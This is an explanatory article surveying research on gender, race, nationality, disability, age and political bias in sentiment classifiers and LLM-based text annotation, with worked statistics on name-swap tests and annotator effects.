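A classifier that learns to treat "Spielberg" as positive and "Leeds" as negative can also learn to treat ordinary people's names as positive or negative. Researchers test for this with pairs of sentences that differ only in the person they mention and should therefore get the same score.

### One template and two names

*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) introduced the best-known test of this kind. One of the test's templates is "The conversation with X was heartbreaking", where X can be "Ebony", a name associated with African Americans, or "Amanda", a name associated with European Americans. A system that scores sadness from 0 to 1 might give the sentence 0.72 with "Ebony" and 0.70 with "Amanda", a difference of 0.02.

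One such difference proves little, because "Ebony" is also a dark wood and the system might be reacting to that. Kiritchenko and Mohammad therefore used twenty names for each group, half of them female, and compared the two groups' average scores. They repeated this for 20 emotion words in each of seven templates, and for four neutral templates such as "I saw X in the market", which gave 7 × 20 + 4 = 144 differences per system.

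A paired t-test then shows whether the differences lean one way more consistently than chance would explain:

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the average difference, $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ is their number. Suppose two systems both score the African American names 0.01 higher on average. If the first system's differences have a standard deviation of 0.02, $t$ = 0.01 / (0.02/12) = 6. If the second system's have a standard deviation of 0.10, $t$ is only 1.2. The first system clearly tends to score these names higher, but the second might have no such tendency.

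For a single test, researchers usually accept a lean as real if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Kiritchenko and Mohammad ran 438 tests, so about 22 could have shown a lean by chance even if every system were even-handed. They therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. A lean then counted as real only if its probability under chance was below 0.05/438, or about 0.0001, which for 144 pairs requires a $t$ of about 4 instead of 2.

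The gender test worked the same way, but mostly compared phrases such as "my mom" and "my dad". Ten pairs of phrases and one comparison of average scores for female and male names gave 11 × 144 = 1,584 differences.

### 219 entries in one competition

Teams in a 2018 competition to score the emotion in tweets received all 8,640 sentences. Fifty teams made 219 submissions, each scoring anger, fear, joy, sadness or valence from 0 to 1. The organisers told the teams only that there would be a second test set of unknown origin, so no team could tune its system to pass it.

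| Task | Higher for women | Higher for men | No significant gender difference | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names | No significant race difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 21 | 13 | 12 | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 12 | 23 | 11 | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Joy | 25 | 8 | 12 | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Sadness | 18 | 16 | 12 | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Valence | 22 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 29 | 3 |

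Depending on the task, 73% to 86% of submissions consistently gave one gender higher scores, and only 8% to 24% showed no significant difference by race. Most systems gave sentences with African American names higher scores for anger, fear and sadness, and lower scores for joy. The gender results were more mixed, though more systems gave higher fear scores to sentences about men and higher joy scores to sentences about women.

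Many teams used the same lists of emotional words and the same pre-trained models, so they could have picked up one bias from one source, and the 219 submissions are not independent pieces of evidence. Kiritchenko and Mohammad conclude that bias was more widespread for race than for gender, but the two tests also differ in method. Each race score is an average over twenty names, which reduces the effect of any single name and makes a small bias easier to detect.

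The differences were mostly small. Among the systems with a significant gender difference, the average difference was at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the race differences were even smaller. The largest difference for any single pair was 0.34. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023) explain in *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* that, for reviews with one to five stars, an average gap of 3% is equivalent to taking one star off twelve of every hundred reviews that mention the group, or to turning three of them from five stars to one.

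A system could also pass the test if its scores varied erratically. On the four emotion tasks, the systems with no significant gender difference changed their scores by 0.04 to 0.05 on a typical pair, about twice as much as the others, but sometimes the male version scored higher and sometimes the female version did. Most of these systems also ranked poorly on ordinary tweets. The more accurate systems tended to change their scores less, but many of them consistently scored one gender higher.

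Nobody had scored the sentences by hand, so the competition can't show whether the systems were more or less biased than people.

### Where the bias came from

Kiritchenko and Mohammad also tested a simple baseline, a support vector machine trained only on the single words in the competition's labelled tweets. If the labelled tweets had caused the racial bias, the baseline should have shown it too. But its race differences varied by less than 0.002, compared with up to 0.15 for the submitted systems. On four of the five tasks, its differences were also in the opposite direction to those of most systems. For example, it gave slightly higher anger scores to sentences with European American names.

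This suggests that the racial bias came from something the teams had added, such as word lists or text representations learned from other data, but the researchers didn't know exactly which resources each team had used, and they left the cause open. They also point out that a different learning method can strengthen, hide or reverse a bias in the same training data. The baseline's gender differences were much larger, varying by 0.09 to 0.2, so the labelled tweets probably did contribute to the gender bias. The organisers had collected those tweets by searching for emotion words, which can create misleading patterns.

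Word vectors are a plausible source of the racial bias. A word vector is a list of numbers, often 300, that represents a word. A program learns the numbers from the text surrounding each word in a huge collection of writing, so words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. A classifier can then score a word that never appeared in its labelled data. If it has learned that "excellent" is positive, it will also score "superb" as positive, because the two vectors are alike. Names also have vectors, which reflect what people write around them.

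ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, a 2017 tutorial by Robyn Speer, shows this in a few steps. Speer took a popular set of word vectors called GloVe, which its makers had trained on web pages, and a standard list of positive and negative words. A simple classifier learned to tell the two kinds of word apart from their vectors:

$$s(w) = \beta \cdot v_w + b$$

where $v_w$ is the vector of the word $w$, and $\beta$ and $b$ are learned weights. A score above zero means that the word is more likely positive than negative. The classifier was right about 95% of the listed words that Speer had held back from training. To score a sentence, the program averaged the scores of its words.

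| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| Let's go get Italian food | 2.04 |
| Let's go get Chinese food | 1.41 |
| Let's go get Mexican food | 0.39 |
| My name is Emily | 2.23 |
| My name is Heather | 1.40 |
| My name is Yvette | 0.98 |
| My name is Shaniqua | −0.47 |

The sentences about names have four words each, so the gap of 2.70 between the "Emily" and "Shaniqua" sentences means that the names differ by about 10.8. Nobody had labelled either name as good or bad, but their scores differ by roughly as much as those of "fragile" (−4.0) and "world-famous" (6.9).

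Speer then scored about 150 names typical of white, Black, Hispanic and Muslim people. A name's group accounted for 21% of the variation in the scores. The F-statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, was 13.0. It rose to 15.6 with vectors trained on Google News, so avoiding the rougher parts of the web didn't help. With ConceptNet's own vectors, which its developers had adjusted to remove some prejudices, the F-statistic fell to 3.8 and accuracy rose to 97%.

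Speer concludes that reducing bias involves no trade-off with accuracy. The experiment only weakly supports that as a general rule, because ConceptNet's vectors also draw on a large database of facts about words, which alone could explain the gain in accuracy. But the experiment clearly shows that word vectors can bias a sentiment score even when no label is biased.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Beyond English*, compared classifiers that learned only from the words in labelled Amazon reviews with versions of BERT first trained on a large collection of other text. The review-only classifiers were the most biased for both gender and race in every language tested, which suggests that outside text was not the main source of bias. The German one sometimes changed its label from very positive to very negative when a sentence mentioned a minority. BERT's changes were more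 varied and less extreme.

The two results are compatible if they have different causes. A word-only classifier can give a rare word a strong weight because of a handful of reviews, and training on more text corrects such accidents. Such a classifier gives no weight to a word that wasn't in its training data, which may be why names like "Lakisha" hardly changed the 2018 baseline's scores. Outside text can therefore reduce accidental biases and still introduce widely shared ones.

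### Nationality, disability and age

Later researchers extended the method to other groups, often using real texts instead of templates. Barriere and Cifuentes (2024), in *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, took 8,891 random English tweets and replaced the people's names with common names from other countries. They then ran popular trained classifiers on the results, including a sentiment classifier with more than four million downloads a month.

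| Origin of the inserted names | Change in "negative" labels | Change in "positive" labels | Change in "anger" labels | Change in "hate" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +5.4% | −4.6% | +2.7% | +23.5% |
| India | +7.9% | −4.4% | +8.7% | +10.0% |
| Spain | +6.0% | −6.5% | −0.4% | +6.0% |
| Poland | +3.4% | −6.3% | −2.4% | +9.5% |
| Morocco | +4.2% | −5.2% | +60.3% | +2.0% |

Even British names made the tweets look more negative. Barriere and Cifuentes attribute this to the name swap itself, which can make a tweet read slightly oddly, so comparing countries with each other is more informative. Sentiment differed by only a few percent between countries, but Moroccan names raised the number of anger labels by 60%. For hate speech, by contrast, British names raised the number of labels the most. Hate labels were so rare, however, that an increase of 23.5% affected only about two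 tweets in a thousand.

Part of the explanation may be how familiar a name is to the classifier. Barriere and Cifuentes measured this by perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a sentence low probability. Among versions of the same tweet with different names, those with higher perplexity tended to get less positive scores, with a correlation of −0.14. Familiarity would then account for about 2% of the variation, so it can't be the main cause. *Language-Agnostic Bias Detection in Language Models with Bias Probing* (2023) reports a similar pattern in six models, each trained on a single language. Large, long-established minorities, who probably write much of the text in that language, got better scores than newer ones. Syrians, Israelis and Afghans ranked low in most of the models, which might also reflect news of wars.

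The cause of bias against disability is sometimes easy to see. *Automated Ableism* (Venkit, Srinath and Wilson, 2023) found that TextBlob, a free sentiment tool, scored "My neighbour is a tall person" at 0 and "My neighbour is a blind person" at −0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the paper's template sentences, clinical terms such as "depression", "hearing loss" and "attention deficit disorder" lowered VADER's scores by an average of 0.25, probably because VADER counts words like "depression" and "loss" as negative wherever they occur. The gap also appeared in real posts from Reddit and Twitter. Venkit and colleagues attribute the bias to associations that the models learned in training, but VADER's scores come from human ratings of single words, so they can be biased against a group even if no rater was thinking about that group.

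Word lists may also explain much of the age bias that Díaz, Johnson and colleagues found in fifteen sentiment tools in *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (2018). They took 121 sentences from a community of older bloggers and changed "old" to "young". The "young" versions were 66% more likely to get a positive score, relative to a neutral one. But their statistical model includes a separate factor of 0.59 for trained classifiers. Multiplying 1.66 by 0.59 gives 0.98, which means that these classifiers had almost no preference for "young". Some of the swaps also changed the meaning, such as turning "Old age is worth waiting for" into "Young age is worth waiting for", which doesn't make sense.

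### Bias carried from one language to another

Few languages have as many labelled reviews as English. Developers therefore often take a model trained on text in many languages, train it further on English reviews and then use it in another language, such as German. A bias could come from the multilingual text or the English reviews.

*Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* separates these two routes by comparing three classifiers for each of five languages. For German, the first starts from a German BERT and trains on German reviews. The second starts from a multilingual BERT and trains on the same German reviews, so any extra bias must come from the multilingual model. The third also starts from the multilingual BERT but trains on English reviews.

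The third classifier was usually at least as biased as the first, and sometimes far more. Most of the increase in racial bias came from the multilingual model in German and from the English reviews in Spanish. On average, racial bias did not favour the minority in any language. Gender bias could favour either gender, and in German and Spanish it was lower with the multilingual model. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had predicted this because both languages mark gender in their grammar, and they expected the other languages in the model's training data to dilute that signal.

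The English training set had over two million reviews, ten times as many as the others, so the third classifier differed in quantity of data as well as language. The extra data evidently didn't prevent bias. Bias also varied substantially between runs that started from different random weights, even when accuracy was stable, so the researchers took a majority vote of five runs to reduce this variation. A company that trains a classifier only once could get a fairer or less fair one by chance, and couldn't tell which from an accuracy test.

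### Language models as scorers

Kumar, Urlana and colleagues (2025), in *No LLM is Free From Bias*, gave the 8,640 sentences from the 2018 competition to four small language models and asked them to score the intensity of the emotion from 1 to 100. All four gave slightly higher scores to sentences about women. The direction of the racial differences varied by model. Mistral 7B consistently scored emotions higher with European American names, while Phi-3.5 scored them slightly higher with African American names. Like most of the 2018 systems, Llama 3.1 scored anger and fear higher and joy lower with African American names, but it also scored sadness lower.

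Kumar and colleagues compared averages without a significance test, so some of these small gaps may be noise. The models had about one to eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of late 2026. It would be risky to assume that a larger model shares their biases, or that it has none.

*Bias in the Tails* (2026) tested what language models write rather than how they score text. Models including GPT-4o-mini summarised the same résumés under different names, and VADER then scored the sentiment of the summaries. The groups' average scores differed by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The models' choice of words did shift somewhat with the name, in ways that VADER's scores didn't reflect.

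More recent models can still react strongly to a change of gender when the question is charged. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (Bolzoni and Capraro, 2026) tested ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026. The models rated, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it would be to abuse someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. GPT-5.5's average rating was 6.10 when the victim was a man and 1.04 when the victim was a woman. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 7.00 and 1.48, but rated torture at 7.00 for both genders. Three models gave the same answer every time, regardless of the victim's gender or the kind of violence.

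These are moral judgements, and a five-point gap on one extreme question does not imply a similar gap on hotel reviews. Each average also comes from up to fifty runs of a single question, which show how stable the answer is but not how the model would treat a differently worded dilemma. The result does rule out the idea that developers have trained current models to ignore gender in general. Because the models differed so much, finding no bias in one is little evidence that another is unbiased.

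### Names, templates and small gaps

The 2018 sentences are short and artificial, and few people would write "The situation makes Latisha feel irritated" in a review. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) calls the collection "a bias stress test rather than a demographic mirror". It can show that a system reacts to names, but the reaction may be larger or smaller in ordinary text. Kiritchenko and Mohammad found that gendered words tended to change scores more in neutral sentences than in the set as a whole, presumably because little else in a neutral sentence affects the score.

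Real tweets avoid this problem but can end up with names that don't fit. *BTC-SAM* (2025) describes a compromise in which a language model writes varied sentences about one group and then produces matching versions for another. The test might then reflect the model's writing habits, which can be very repetitive.

Names are also imperfect stand-ins for race or nationality. "Nancy" and "Roger" may suggest an older person than "Josh" does, and some names suggest a social class. A gap in scores between two lists of names could reflect any of these, or the reputation of a politician or celebrity who shares one of the names. In *Obscured but Not Erased*, Pelosio, Batra and colleagues (2025) point out that "Mohammed" is now among the most registered names in the UK, although many people associate it with the Middle East. When they replaced nationalities with typical first names in questions that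 invited a stereotype but gave too little information to answer, GPT-4o made 68% as many errors as it had with the nationalities stated. A test that uses only names may therefore understate a model's bias when a text mentions a group explicitly.

When a person's name lowers the sentiment score, the model may be reacting to race, class or age. Which one it is makes no difference to that person, but it matters more to a developer who wants to fix the fault.

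Whether a small gap does any harm depends on what happens to the score. Suppose a hotel chain scores the reviews that mention its staff by name, and the classifier scores African American names 0.01 lower. If single reviews typically vary by $\sigma$ = 0.2, the random error in the difference between two averages of $n$ reviews each is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

For two employees with 100 reviews each, the random error is 0.028, which is large enough to hide the bias. For two groups of employees with 10,000 reviews each, it is 0.003. The bias is then more than three times as large as the random error, and a manager could easily mistake it for a real difference in service.

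A small bias can matter more when a system ranks people than when it applies a fixed cut-off. Suppose scores are evenly distributed from 0 to 1 and a company investigates every staff review that scores below 0.3. If the classifier scores reviews of some staff 0.01 too low, they face one extra investigation per hundred reviews. Kiritchenko and Mohammad give the example of a customer support system that answers an angry man before an equally angry woman. If the system answers the highest anger scores first and consistently scores the man 0.01 higher, he will be answered before her every time.

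## Political bias in sentiment scores

Politicians' names can change a sentiment score, as other people's names can. Researchers use these scores to compare parties, candidates and newspapers, so a classifier that scores one party's politicians a few points too low can produce a false political finding.

### Twenty-four Polish politicians

Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2025), in *High risk of political bias in black box emotion inference models*, audited a Polish sentiment model that they had built for another project. They had used a word list to select 10,000 posts, most of them emotional, from about 1.25 million social media posts by journalists, politicians, campaign groups and ordinary users. Twenty psychology students were told to rate the emotion they read in the text, and five of them rated each post. The team then trained a Polish version of RoBERTa on about 8,000 of the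 posts. Its valence scores for posts it had not seen had a correlation of 0.87 with the students' ratings, so it was a good classifier by the usual test.

The audit covered 24 well-known politicians taken from opinion polls about trust. The model scored each name by itself, in neutral sentences such as "[Name] likes to read books before bedtime", and in political sentences such as "[Name] is a staunch supporter of free trade agreements". Scores for the names alone ranged from 42.3 to 56.6 out of 100.

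The team then used a regression to see how much of this variation went with party and gender:

$$\text{score}_i = \alpha + \beta_{\text{party}(i)} + \gamma \cdot \text{woman}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\alpha$ is the expected score of a man from the ruling coalition, United Right, $\beta$ is how many points higher another party's politicians score, $\gamma$ is the difference for women, and $\varepsilon$ is the unexplained remainder. Each politician was weighted by the number of training texts that named them. Two appeared in none, which left 22 politicians.

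| Points above a man from United Right | Names alone | Neutral sentences | Political sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Left (left) | 3.0 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Civic Coalition (centre) | 5.8 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Third Way (centre-right) | 5.7 | 9.1 | 2.7 |
| Confederation (right to far right) | 6.2 | 8.4 | 2.6 |
| Women | 9.8 | 10.1 | 1.9 |
| Variance explained | 66.5% | 52.0% | 66.2% |
| Permutation p-value | 0.008 | 0.049 | 0.018 |

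The 66.5% is less impressive than it looks, because a regression with five predictors and 22 observations would explain about 24% of the variance even in pure noise. The team's permutation test, which shuffled the scores among the politicians 100,000 times, allows for this. For the names alone, only 0.8% of the shuffles fit as well as the real scores.

Party alone explained 48.5% of the variation in scores (p = 0.051). The result was clearly significant only after the team added gender, and the sample had just two women, both from United Right. Adding gender in effect removes their two high scores, which had obscured the differences between parties, though it raises each opposition party's lead by only about 0.4 points. The team chose this model because it fitted best after a correction for the number of predictors, and choosing it this way makes its p-value somewhat too low. The 9.8-point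 estimate for women is based on two people, so it is weak evidence about gender.

All four opposition parties, from New Left to the far-right end of Confederation, scored above the ruling coalition, so the model seems to have been biased against the government more than towards the left or the right. In political sentences, which are closest to what a researcher would score, the bias was only two or three points. A bias of that size matters more for averages than for single posts.

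### Retraining without the politicians

To find the source of the lean, Plisiecki and colleagues removed the 459 training texts that named any of the politicians, less than 6% of the training set, and retrained the model. Party and gender then explained 42.1% of the variance in scores for names alone (p = 0.076), 22.4% for neutral sentences and 10.4% for political ones. The last two figures are no higher than noise would produce. Civic Coalition's lead on names alone fell from 5.8 points to 1.6.

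Much of the effect therefore seems to have come from a small number of texts. But the experiment had no control model trained without 459 random texts, and retraining alone can change a classifier's bias, as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found. Bias fell in all three kinds of test, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Some of the remaining bias may come from texts about Lech Kaczyński, a former president and the twin brother of the politician mentioned most often in the training texts. The team did not remove posts about him. The Polish RoBERTa could also have learned associations with the names before it was trained on labelled posts.

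### Annotators' politics or the tone of the posts

Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that the annotators' politics most likely caused the lean. On their account, the student annotators gave slightly too low scores to posts about politicians they disliked, and the model learned to associate the lower scores with the politicians' names. The main rival explanation is that posts about the government really were more negative, in which case the model could have learned its lean from correct labels, as the shop's classifier did with the word "Leeds".

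Retraining can't distinguish between these explanations, because removing the texts removes both their labels and their tone. The team therefore added the average valence label of the texts that mentioned each politician to the regression as another predictor. This made almost no difference, and Civic Coalition's lead stayed at 5.7 points. The team concluded that the tone of the posts was not the cause.

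Annotators supplied those labels, so the averages can't distinguish annotator bias from real differences between the posts. Suppose posts about the government have an average label of 40 and posts about the opposition 46. The posts might really differ by six points, or they might all deserve 43, with annotators scoring posts about the government three points too low and posts about the opposition three points too high. If the average label fails to predict the names' scores, that counts about equally against the team's explanation and the rival one.

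A model mostly uses a name to account for the part of a post's label that the other words don't explain, and a plain average doesn't measure this. Even a better measure might not show whether the annotators were biased. If critics of the government often wrote posts like "Another brilliant success for the minister", annotators would correctly label them negative. A model that missed the sarcasm could still reduce its error by treating the minister's name as negative.

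The team's other arguments are also weak. They argue that a cause in the texts is less likely because annotators agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.60 (the share of variation in single ratings that comes from real differences between texts). But a lean shared by all twenty annotators would not have reduced their agreement. The team also found that the party differences barely changed when they added the public's trust in each politician to the regression. This suggests that the model did not simply reflect national opinion, but the posts came largely from journalists, politicians and campaigners, whose tone could differ from the public's.

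The most direct evidence about the annotators is a short questionnaire. *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* (2024), an earlier version of the audit, reports it in full. Fifteen of the twenty annotators replied, five months after the labelling. All fifteen agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, thirteen of them strongly. On whether the government should reduce income differences, five agreed, five disagreed and five took neither side.

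Confederation's politicians scored at least as high as New Left's, even though annotators with these views might be expected to favour New Left and dislike Confederation, the most conservative party. Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that the annotators' feelings about the government may have been stronger than their loyalties to left or right. That is plausible for Polish students in those years, but the questionnaire had no questions about the government, and its answers were anonymous, so they can't be matched to anyone's labels. In the 2025 version, Plisiecki and colleagues move the results to an appendix and call them tentative.

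With only 22 politicians, the comparison between New Left and Confederation is very uncertain. The published standard errors give a 95% interval of about 3 to 9 points for Civic Coalition's lead on names alone, −2 to 8 for New Left's, and 0 to 13 for Confederation's. The data support a gap between the ruling coalition and its largest rival, but they can't rank the opposition parties. The audit is also better evidence of bias than of its cause, and it can't show whether the lean came from annotators' politics.

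### The same sentence from different parties

Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, had already run a cleaner test in Austria by giving coders the same text with different party names. They asked ten coders whether 200 statements on immigration from election manifestos were positive, negative or neutral towards it. Each coder saw a randomly chosen version of each statement, which might begin "We Greens stand for" or "We Social Democrats stand for", or name no party. Real differences between the parties' statements therefore can't explain the results.

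Vallejo Vera and Driggers reanalysed the data in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) and found that naming the Greens made coders 22 percentage points more likely to choose "positive". Most of these answers would otherwise have been "neutral". Naming the far-right Freedom Party moved answers towards "negative", though the original abstract describes this effect the other way round, apparently by mistake. The two mainstream parties' names had no detectable effect. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer also found signs that coders relied on the party name when a statement was ambiguous.

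These coders may have been drawing on what they knew about the parties rather than favouring one they liked. An Austrian who reads "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" could reasonably expect the Greens and the Freedom Party to mean different things by it. That knowledge helps if the aim is to work out what a party meant. But if the aim is to find out whether parties' language differs, the coder's expectation creates part of the difference the study reports.

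The experiment makes the Polish team's explanation more believable because it shows that a political name alone can change a human label. But the coders' labels changed because of what they knew about parties, while the Polish team's explanation depends on how annotators felt about them. Researchers could test that explanation directly by asking annotators with known politics to label the Polish posts, some with the names swapped or hidden.

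### Word lists as a remedy

People who rate single words for a word list don't see which politician a sentence is about, so in 2024 Plisiecki and colleagues proposed word lists as an "ideologically neutral alternative" to trained classifiers. By 2025, they said only that lists are less likely to pass on their raters' bias and should not be assumed free of it.

When a sentiment score comes from a word list, swapping one politician's name for another leaves the score unchanged if neither name is on the list. Researchers can also read the list and correct an entry they think is unfair, which they can't easily do with the millions of weights in a trained classifier.

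But people also rated the words in sentiment lists, and these raters may have the same political associations for words such as "immigrant", "tax" or "police". A list can favour one party even if its ratings are unbiased. "We will end poverty and stop corruption" contains two very negative nouns, so a party that campaigns against social problems can score lower than one that talks about prosperity. A simple list doesn't show who is the target of an insult. It gives "Nowak exposed Kowalski's shameful lies" a single negative score, although the sentence is favourable to Nowak.

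A list's scores are also much less accurate. Plisiecki (2026), in *Reducing social biases in text-based emotion prediction using semantic blinding*, compared the methods on the Polish posts. Averaged word scores correlated at 0.57 with the annotators' valence ratings, compared with 0.88 for a trained RoBERTa. A researcher who switched to the list would avoid a lean of a few points but get far more error on each text, and some of that error might differ by party.

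Plisiecki proposes a compromise, a model that receives each word's emotional score and grammatical role but not the word itself. The model reached a correlation of 0.72. When it scored the politicians, party and gender explained 8% to 14% of the variance, less than would be expected from noise.

This is encouraging, but the test could have missed a fairly large bias. The new model's scores for names alone varied about twice as much around the regression's predictions as the old model's had, so the 95% interval for Civic Coalition's lead under the new model runs from about −7 to 9 points, which includes the original 5.8. A more sensitive comparison that pooled the names and sentences implies that the new model kept about a fifth of the old party and gender pattern, though the true share could be anything from none to around 60%.

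Scores probably vary among names because a separate trained model supplies the word scores, and it can score any word, even a surname. A politician's name can therefore still raise or lower the result, though apparently not along party lines. The model also handles grammar crudely. It scored "I am happy, and tall" at 0.69 and "I am happy, and not tall" at 0.43, although "not tall" expresses nothing negative.

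### Party names and language models

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about political parties, so party names might affect their annotations as they affect people's. In *LLMs as annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) repeated the Austrian experiment with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3. They gave each model all 200 statements, with each party name in turn and with no party name.

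Party names shifted the models' labels in the same directions as the coders'. Across all four models, naming the Greens raised the probability of a "positive" label by 14 percentage points, and naming the Freedom Party raised that of a "negative" label by 17. Overall, naming the two mainstream parties also shifted the models' labels, though it had not shifted the coders'. In their 2024 version, Vallejo Vera and Driggers used the same statistical method for models and coders, and estimated a Green effect of 46 points for the models and 22 for the coders. The gap between 14 and 46 comes from the choice of method, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

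Of the statements that GPT-4o had called neutral without a party name, 18% became positive when they were attributed to the Social Democrats and none became negative. The human coders' labels, by contrast, moved in both directions about equally. Some of that movement is random error from disagreement between coders, because each coder saw only one version of a statement.

Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect, so it is safer to delete party names before labelling if the study doesn't need them. The problem may be limited to divisive subjects. On 200 statements about mostly less contentious matters, naming a party changed some models' labels, but which party was named made no systematic difference.

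### Which way language models lean

The largest test of political names is by Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*. They inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European news reports and asked seven models, in six languages, for the sentiment towards the politician. They had excluded sentences that a change of name would make false or ungrammatical, so each sentence should have kept its label. To measure how far it did, they used entropy:

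$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of names for which the model chose label $k$. If all names get the same label, $H$ is zero. If 90% get "positive" and 10% get "neutral", it is 0.47. Every model showed some inconsistency in every language.

Elbouanani and colleagues also compared average scores, because entropy doesn't show which politicians the scores favour. Politicians of the left, centre-left and centre scored higher than average, while those of the right and far right scored lower. The differences were larger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. Larger models were more accurate but also more biased, perhaps because they contained more information about the politicians.

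As a control, the team replaced each politician with an invented person of the same gender, age and country. Most of the political gap disappeared, and accuracy rose slightly. The models were therefore reacting mainly to what they had learned about particular politicians. Women's names still scored slightly higher, and Russian and other non-Western names slightly lower. Replacing real names with invented ones is a practical remedy when readers can understand a sentence without knowing who it is about.

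On other tasks, errors that look like a liberal bias may have another cause. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small open models label 280 tweets about abortion as for, against or neither. Human labelers marked 67.5% as against, while Zephyr marked 27.9% and Mistral and Qwen each marked 43.9%. A researcher using the models' labels would greatly underestimate opposition to abortion, which looks like a liberal bias. But the models also used "neither" too often, and a general tendency to do that would shrink the majority view most. If opponents of abortion had been the minority, the same tendency could have made the public look more conservative than it was. None of the four prompts Kotte tried corrected the error, and the best combination of model and prompt still marked only 53.9% as against.

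The same models erred in different directions on hate speech. In a sample where 43% of tweets were hateful, Mistral labelled 75% as hateful and Qwen 71%. Zephyr labelled exactly 43%, but it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. Each kind of mistake affected about 13.6% of the sample, so they cancelled out in the total. A correct total therefore doesn't rule out bias, because the missed tweets and the wrongly flagged ones could come from different political groups.

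Judging whether a news item is biased is harder still. Banik, Rahman and colleagues (2025) studied headlines and Facebook posts about the war between Israel and Hamas in *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives*. Three researchers labelled each item as unbiased, biased against Israel, biased against Palestine, or one of four other categories. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.65 to 0.68 before they discussed their differences. Without detailed guidelines, GPT-5's agreement with their final labels was only 0.34, though definitions of the categories helped. Versions of BERT and RoBERTa labelled too many items unbiased, while FLAN-T5, a small instruction-following model, often labelled items biased when the researchers had not. The models also tended to confuse the views of people quoted in a report with those of its author. These results don't show that any model favoured one side. They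 also can't show that the three researchers were neutral, because their own labels were the standard.

Comparisons suggest that models sometimes lean little more than people do, as in Törnberg's test with senators' tweets. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that a left lean is unavoidable, but it cites one finding that GPT-4 was only slightly to the left of human raters when it classified the politics of news sources, and another that models lean left on some topics and right on others. To correct for political bias, a researcher would need to measure the error for the particular model, topic and label rather than move every score a few points to the right.

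## Language models that label from written instructions

A language model can label hate speech without any labelled examples for the task. This avoids bias from task-specific training data, such as annotators misreading a dialect or marking down a politician they dislike. Bias can still come from the text the model first trained on, the preferences its developers used to tune it, the wording of the codebook, the list of answer options, and anything the prompt reveals about who wrote the text being labelled.

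### Label names and the training text

A language model learns strong associations for words such as "rally" and "hateful" from its training text before a researcher defines them. If a codebook defines a word differently from ordinary usage, the model may follow ordinary usage instead. Accuracy tests seldom reveal this, because both meanings usually lead to the same label.

In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow a label's definition or its name by attaching each definition to the wrong name. One dataset consists of US news reports of protests, in eight categories that include "rally" and "march". If the definition of a march appeared under the name "rally", for example, a model that followed the codebook would label a march "rally". Mistral 7B, a small open model, followed the swapped definitions on 10.8% of reports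 and gave the original label on 55.8%. These are averages over ten swaps, each tested on 1,000 reports. For sentences from party manifestos, with 49 categories, the figures were 3.2% and 30.3%.

A person might also assume that such a codebook contained a misprint and ignore it. Real codebooks rarely contradict their label names so directly, and larger models might follow codebooks better. The experiment shows that a label's name can override its definition, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary work.

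Better accuracy is weak evidence that a model applies the written rule. When Mishra and colleagues trained two models on correctly labelled examples, accuracy improved. But when the label definitions were swapped, the trained models gave the original labels more often than before, by 5 to 29 percentage points. They followed the definitions more often in only one of six cases, by 2 points. Suppose a codebook says that insults about a person's opinions are not hate speech. A model could score well against the human labels and still flag many of these insults, because people often call them hateful.

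### Preferences used in tuning

The reward model used in tuning learns from judgements, by people or by another model, on which of two answers to a prompt is better. Developers train it so that the difference in scores predicts the choice:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. They then tune the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the standard version of this method, the ideal result is

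$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability of the answer $y$ before tuning, $\pi(y)$ is its probability afterwards, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a model is equally likely to call a borderline joke "offensive" or "harmless", and 55% of raters prefer "offensive". The difference in reward is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If $\beta$ is 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of "offensive" by $e^2$, or about 7.4, which raises its probability from 50% to 88%. At temperature zero, the model would label every such joke offensive, although the raters were almost evenly split. Real training only approximates this formula, but the example shows how tuning can turn a slight preference among raters into a much stronger one in the model.

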